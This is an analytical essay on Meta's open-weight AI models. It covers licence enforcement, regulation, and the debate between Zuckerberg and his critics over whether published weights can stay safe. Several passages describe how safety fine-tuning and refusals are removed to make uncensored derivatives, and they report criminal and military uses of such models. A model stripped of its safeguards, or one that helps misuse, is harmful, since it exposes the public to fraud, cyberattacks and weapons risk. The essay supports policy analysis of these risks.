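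A better-documented breach involved the Chinese military. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early 13-billion-weight Llama model to build ChatBIT. They designed the tool to process military intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy.

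In this case the early stages were simple because the researchers had published a paper under their names that described the tool as built on Llama. But a California judgment would be very hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute, and it could not retrieve the weights.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It also extended the permission to close US allies. The written policy still banned military uses, but Meta made exceptions to it. Meta now invites government agencies and others to apply for exceptions if the terms forbid their plans. It considers each request separately, so whether a use is allowed depends partly on who applies.

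### Where the terms carry more weight

A company that runs a model on its own servers can skip most of these stages. In January 2024 OpenAI, citing its usage policies, banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI could cut off access without owning a copyright or proving a loss. One drawback of this kind of enforcement is that the provider may have to read private conversations to find abuse. It also depends on the provider wanting to act, and some hosts deliberately sell access to uncensored models.

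It is hard to tell how much AI companies use this power. In a blog post with the same title as the study, Klyman reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when enforcing them. Disclosure improved somewhat in a later set of reports, in which 10 of 14 developers gave some general details about enforcement and 8 said whether users could appeal. Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. These figures measure disclosure, so a developer could enforce its rules strictly and still score badly.

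Klyman's study also compares the policies of 30 developers. Those that released their main model's weights banned an average of 24.5 kinds of use, compared with 20 for those that did not. Meta's list of 44 was among the longest. One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban has fewer downsides for a developer that cannot enforce it against individual users.

Still, many users are companies with money and reputations to lose. Klyman expects private firms to comply because of the legal risk, and Henderson and Lemley think some will comply even if they would probably win in court. A defence contractor, for example, had good reason to wait for Meta's permission before building a product on Llama. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer Llama through their cloud services, so they have business relationships with Meta to protect. They can also close customers' accounts. But each cloud company offers models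 from several developers with different rules, and Klyman found little evidence that the companies had built systems to enforce all of those rules.

Careful users can also take the terms too seriously. Llama 3.2's clause against removing safety measures makes no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley worry that it will discourage safety testing while doing little to stop misuse.

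The same pattern will probably hold for Muse Spark Open. Lambert calls its licence "complex and unproven in court" and expects many people to ignore it. He says almost nobody follows Meta's rule about displaying "Built with" labels, and predicts Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. A large company that resells the model without paying would be an obvious target, but a pseudonymous hobbyist probably wouldn't be unless their derivative caused serious harm or attracted a lot of attention.

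### Duties under European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act adds little that could be enforced against a hobbyist who uncensors a Llama model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Even above the threshold, the duties cover only the modification.

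The EU's AI Act puts more duties on the original developer. It exempts open-source models from some of these duties unless it classes the models as carrying systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Developers must disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on their models, but Klyman notes that the Act does not require developers to enforce those policies.

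California's AI Transparency Act requires AI developers to build in a hidden marker that identifies generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt this will achieve much for open-weight models, because revoking a licence has little effect if the developer cannot enforce it.

Some people would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than rely on licence terms. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, so the city did not need to show that anyone had broken a model's licence.

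## How Meta's leaders and their critics argue about removable safeguards

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. He still defends publishing weights, arguing that dangerous information is already public, that outsiders find faults in the models, that defenders can use the same models, and that it would be worse for a few organisations to control AI. Critics dispute all four arguments, though some critics accept that release may still be the right choice.

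### What Meta's leaders have conceded

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the US Senate's majority leader, hosted technology executives and campaigners at a largely closed meeting on AI. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for regulation of social media, said his team had removed Llama 2's safety controls in a few hours for $800. He said the model had then given them instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald.

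The Post relied on two anonymous people familiar with the meeting. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, which summarises a later Politico story, reports that Zuckerberg found the same information through a Google search. Neither account reproduces Llama's answer, so outsiders cannot judge whether the instructions would have worked. In both, Zuckerberg disputes the importance of what Harris's team did, but that does not quite amount to admitting that anyone could do it.

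In his prepared speech that day, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg listed Meta's safeguards but did not mention their removal. The safeguards included filters that cloud companies add to the systems "most people will actually use", but a person who wants an unfiltered model would not use those systems. He also said that Meta were not "zealots" about openness and would reconsider if AI came close to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans.

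On the Dwarkesh Podcast on 18 April 2024, host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can remove safety fine-tuning. He asked how Meta would stop someone from retraining a future model to explain why their smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg clearly conceded the point, answering, "That's true." He expected most people to use the model as released, but thought that some acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff", and called this an issue.

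Other Meta leaders gave different reasons for arguing that release was safe or could be safe. Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's global affairs, told the BBC in July 2023 that the company's open models were in many ways "quite stupid" and a long way from superintelligence. Fortune (2023) reported that he also called them safer than any other open language model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023 that people would use AI "for good and bad ends" and that not every model can or should be open. In his statement, included in the committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), he accepts that people will misuse AI, but this does not amount to conceding that they can remove a model's refusals.

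Joëlle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, argued that a company should open a model once it has safeguards against undue risk. In Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*, Pineau gave two examples of restraint. Meta released Chameleon, which handles text and images, without its ability to generate images, and withheld a model that could mimic a person's voice from a few seconds of recording.

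Whether leaving a capability out is safer than training a model to refuse depends on how the developer leaves it out. Chameleon had learned to produce images before Meta disabled the function. Within weeks of Chameleon's release in 2024, outside researchers published Anole, a fine-tuned version that could produce them again. Nobody outside Meta could do this to the voice model because Meta had not released its weights.

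### Information that is already public

In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg turned his retort to Harris into a general test. Because models learn from material already on the internet, he argued, people should ask whether a model helps people cause harm more than a search engine does. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* compares the dispute to one in the 1990s, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw publishing bomb recipes online.

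Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave senators a reason to doubt this argument in July 2023, when he testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that AI tools could already fill in some of them. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reports that he also said AI could not yet help build such a weapon, and called this a medium-term risk. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Even if his testimony is accurate, it raises more concern about later models than about Llama 2.

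Patel's smallpox example raises the separate objection that a model could give someone new help even if every fact it used were public. A search engine can return a paper on growing viruses, but it can't suggest what to change after a failed experiment, as a model might.

In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked participants to pose as people seeking the 1918 influenza virus and to question both Llama 2 and an uncensored derivative. The derivative gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. But no comparison group used only a search engine, so the experiment could not show how much Llama had added to what participants could find by searching.

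Meta's argument that people can find the same information on Google has become harder to make as its models have improved. It was plausible for Llama 2, but when Meta tested a Muse model without safeguards, the company could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. Meta would need evidence to make the same argument about a model like that.

### Outside scrutiny

Zuckerberg also said at the Senate forum that open-source software is generally safer because more people can examine it, find problems and share the solutions. Two of Meta's critics, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, accepted much of this in a letter about the first Llama, published by the US Senate (2023). They wrote that openness can expose vulnerabilities to a larger community and keep a few corporations from dominating AI. But they objected that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas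 models like Llama "will always be available to bad actors".

The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to fixing flaws. People who run web servers want to install security fixes, but someone who has downloaded an uncensored model doesn't want its refusals restored, and can keep using the old file whatever Meta publishes next. For similar reasons, an opinion piece in The Hill argues that openness brings smaller benefits and higher risks for AI models than for ordinary code.

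Outside scrutiny can still improve later models. Researchers who have the weights can study how refusals work inside a model, which is much harder through a company's website. Meta expects independent inspection of its open models to improve risk testing generally. These are good reasons to give researchers access, but such research and testing do little about copies that criminals already have.

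### Stronger defenders

Zuckerberg bases his argument about defence on computer security. He told Patel that someone who travelled back a year or two, knowing which security holes people would later find, could break into almost any system. A very intelligent AI might find such holes on its own. In his view, society copes by sharing improvements openly, so that banks, hospitals and governments can all upgrade, and an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. In the 2024 letter he added that large institutions have more computing power than most criminals, so they should have the advantage if everyone has similar models.

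Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons did not work like software. Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training and accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had an AI able to counter them.

This is a large exception. A software company can send out a fix within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Many fraud victims also have no security team, so a bank's better defences may not help a pensioner who gets a convincing phone call. The argument is also only a case for giving defenders good models, which many could rent from a closed provider. Open weights help most when a defender cannot send its data to another company, as with some hospitals and government agencies.

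### The danger of concentrated control

Zuckerberg seems to care most about the argument that a very powerful AI controlled by one organisation could be as dangerous as a widely available one. He told Patel that he stays up at night worrying more about the first danger, in which an untrustworthy government or company has a much stronger AI than everyone else. He has a similar concern about Meta's business. Apple and Google decide what Meta may offer on people's phones, and he does not want AI companies to have that kind of power over what Meta builds.

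Publishing weights can also help the governments he is worried about. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing at which LeCun testified, said that releasing capable models helps foreign governments as well as startups and hobbyists. A little over a year later, Reuters reported on the Chinese military researchers who had built a tool on Llama. Zuckerberg had already replied to this objection in his letter. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and would probably steal closed models, so secrecy would mainly shut out startups, universities and small businesses.

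The strength of this argument depends on how well companies can protect their weights. Stealing a file from a guarded server is at least harder than downloading it from a public page, and most criminals lack the resources of an intelligence agency.

The contributor to The Hill calls Meta's campaign for openness "a cynical mask" because Meta gains from it while the public bears the risk of misuse. Meta does gain, but the danger of concentrated power is still real. A more serious difficulty is that open models can limit a leading company's power only if they are nearly as good as its own.

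### Whether weak terms are a reason to keep weights closed

Transformer's November 2024 essay *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* argues bluntly against Meta's approach to safeguards. It compares the company's assurances with its own security research on Llama 3. In Meta's tests, the model could automate "moderately persuasive" spear-phishing, in which a scammer tailors messages to a particular victim. It also complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time. Meta's researchers wrote that they expected developers to add guardrails in "all deployments of Llama 3".

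That expectation is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but a phishing gang has no reason to install a filter against phishing. The essay still says the benefits of releasing the weights may well outweigh the drawbacks, and its main criticism is that Meta obscured what it gave up. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, went further in a 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum. He called models like Llama "unsecured" and wanted companies to stop releasing them until regulators had set requirements for doing so safely.

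The argument that Meta should keep weights closed because its terms are unenforceable also depends on how much harm the model could do. Meta could safely publish a model with no terms at all if it would be useless to criminals even with every refusal removed, but no licence would make it safe to publish a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Weak terms and removable refusals mean only that Meta should not count on either when it estimates what a determined criminal could do.

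Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to make that estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework assesses the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. An analyst first specifies a threat, then describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk open models add and assesses how hard it would be to defend against, stating all assumptions. For example, a model may write a better phishing email, but the scammer still has to get past spam filters and browser warnings.

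Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not shown how much risk open models added. The evidence was stronger for sexual images of children, but that evidence concerns image generators rather than Llama.

Transformer lists three cases of criminal use that do concern Llama:

- Researchers at Indiana University found many AI hacking tools on the dark web that ran on uncensored versions of Llama 2.
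- The security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in a 2023 attack on a North American financial firm.
- A ransomware hacker told another security company that they had used Llama to sort through stolen data.

These cases are good evidence that some criminals use Llama, but they don't show that the criminals would have failed, or even worked more slowly, with another model. By 2025, makers of uncensored models also had plenty of Chinese models to modify, so many users could have switched if Meta had stopped publishing Llama's weights.

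Assessing a model's marginal risk against other open models can miss how risk accumulates. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one. Meta also has to estimate the risk before release, and it cannot withdraw the weights if the estimate is wrong. Uncertainty should therefore count more against publishing a model than against offering it on Meta's own servers.

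The US government also saw both risks and benefits in open models. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* notes that President Biden's October 2023 executive order named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of published weights, but also cited "substantial benefits to innovation". The order directed the Commerce Department to study the question, and in July 2024 the department recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them immediately.

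### Meta's tests for an irreversible release

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk was critical, it would stop development until it could make the model less dangerous.

The 2026 version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. It again has three risk levels. A model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the routes to catastrophe that Meta has identified. Meta may deploy such a model only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

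Several of these rules affect open releases. Meta typically tests a version of a model without safety mitigations before assigning a risk level, which gives it some idea of what an uncensored derivative could do. It also promises to update its published risk report if, for example, it opens a model it had kept closed.

The hardest question is which safeguards should count towards the lower rating. Under the framework, a moderate-risk model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". An uncensored derivative of an open-weight model is very likely, since hobbyists usually publish one within days or weeks. On that reading, refusal training alone should not lower a model's rating from high to moderate. There is a stronger case for counting the removal of dangerous material from the training data, because somebody would have to teach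 the model the missing knowledge to undo it.

The framework also applies a form of marginal risk, because it covers only "net new" catastrophes, which people could not already cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Because the baseline excludes such AI, Meta cannot excuse a dangerous release by pointing to earlier models, including its own. But the framework leaves smaller harms, such as an individual fraud or a faked sexual image, to Meta's other safety processes. People are most likely to use a small uncensored model for those crimes today.

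### What Meta now keeps closed

When LeCun proposed opening the first Llama, Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might use it and that regulators might object, according to GZERO Media. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun at a time when OpenAI was getting most of the attention and Meta wanted to attract talent and investors.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". In July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might retreat from openness. Zuckerberg had made a similar reservation at the Senate forum, so the change was more of emphasis than of principle. In April 2026, Meta launched the first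 version of Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

Competition was another possible reason. Nolan notes that publishing a powerful model lets rivals copy and adapt it. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that this mattered less to Meta because the company did not depend on selling access to models. He told Patel that he would publish even a model that cost $10 billion to develop, "as long as it's helping us". For instance, he said, Meta could save billions if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply. But he said the decision would be trickier if the model became "more of the product itself".

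Meta's business has since moved in that direction. In an interview published by The Capitol Forum, host Teddy Downey points out that Meta has no cloud business, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon use theirs to profit from the boom in AI spending. Meta is spending heavily too, so it has more reason than before to charge for its best model.

In August 2026, the month it released Glimmer, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He made a similar argument to Patel in 2024. But many of the essay's concrete plans are for services, including a personal agent for everyone, free versions for billions of people and an auction for additional computing power.

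A free service lets more people use AI but doesn't give them control over it. Someone whose agent runs on Meta's servers depends on Meta's decisions, much as Meta depends on Apple's. Glimmer gives its users control, but over a much less capable model than Muse Spark.

In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Safety could explain the choice, because Meta can run filters and ban abusive users on a closed model. So could profit, because Meta can sell access to a model that nobody else can host. Comparing how the two models score without safeguards would help to separate these explanations. If Wonder were no more dangerous than Spark Open, safety would be a poor reason for treating them differently. The decision also weakens Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated control, though a strong open model still limits how far any one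 company, including Meta, can get ahead.
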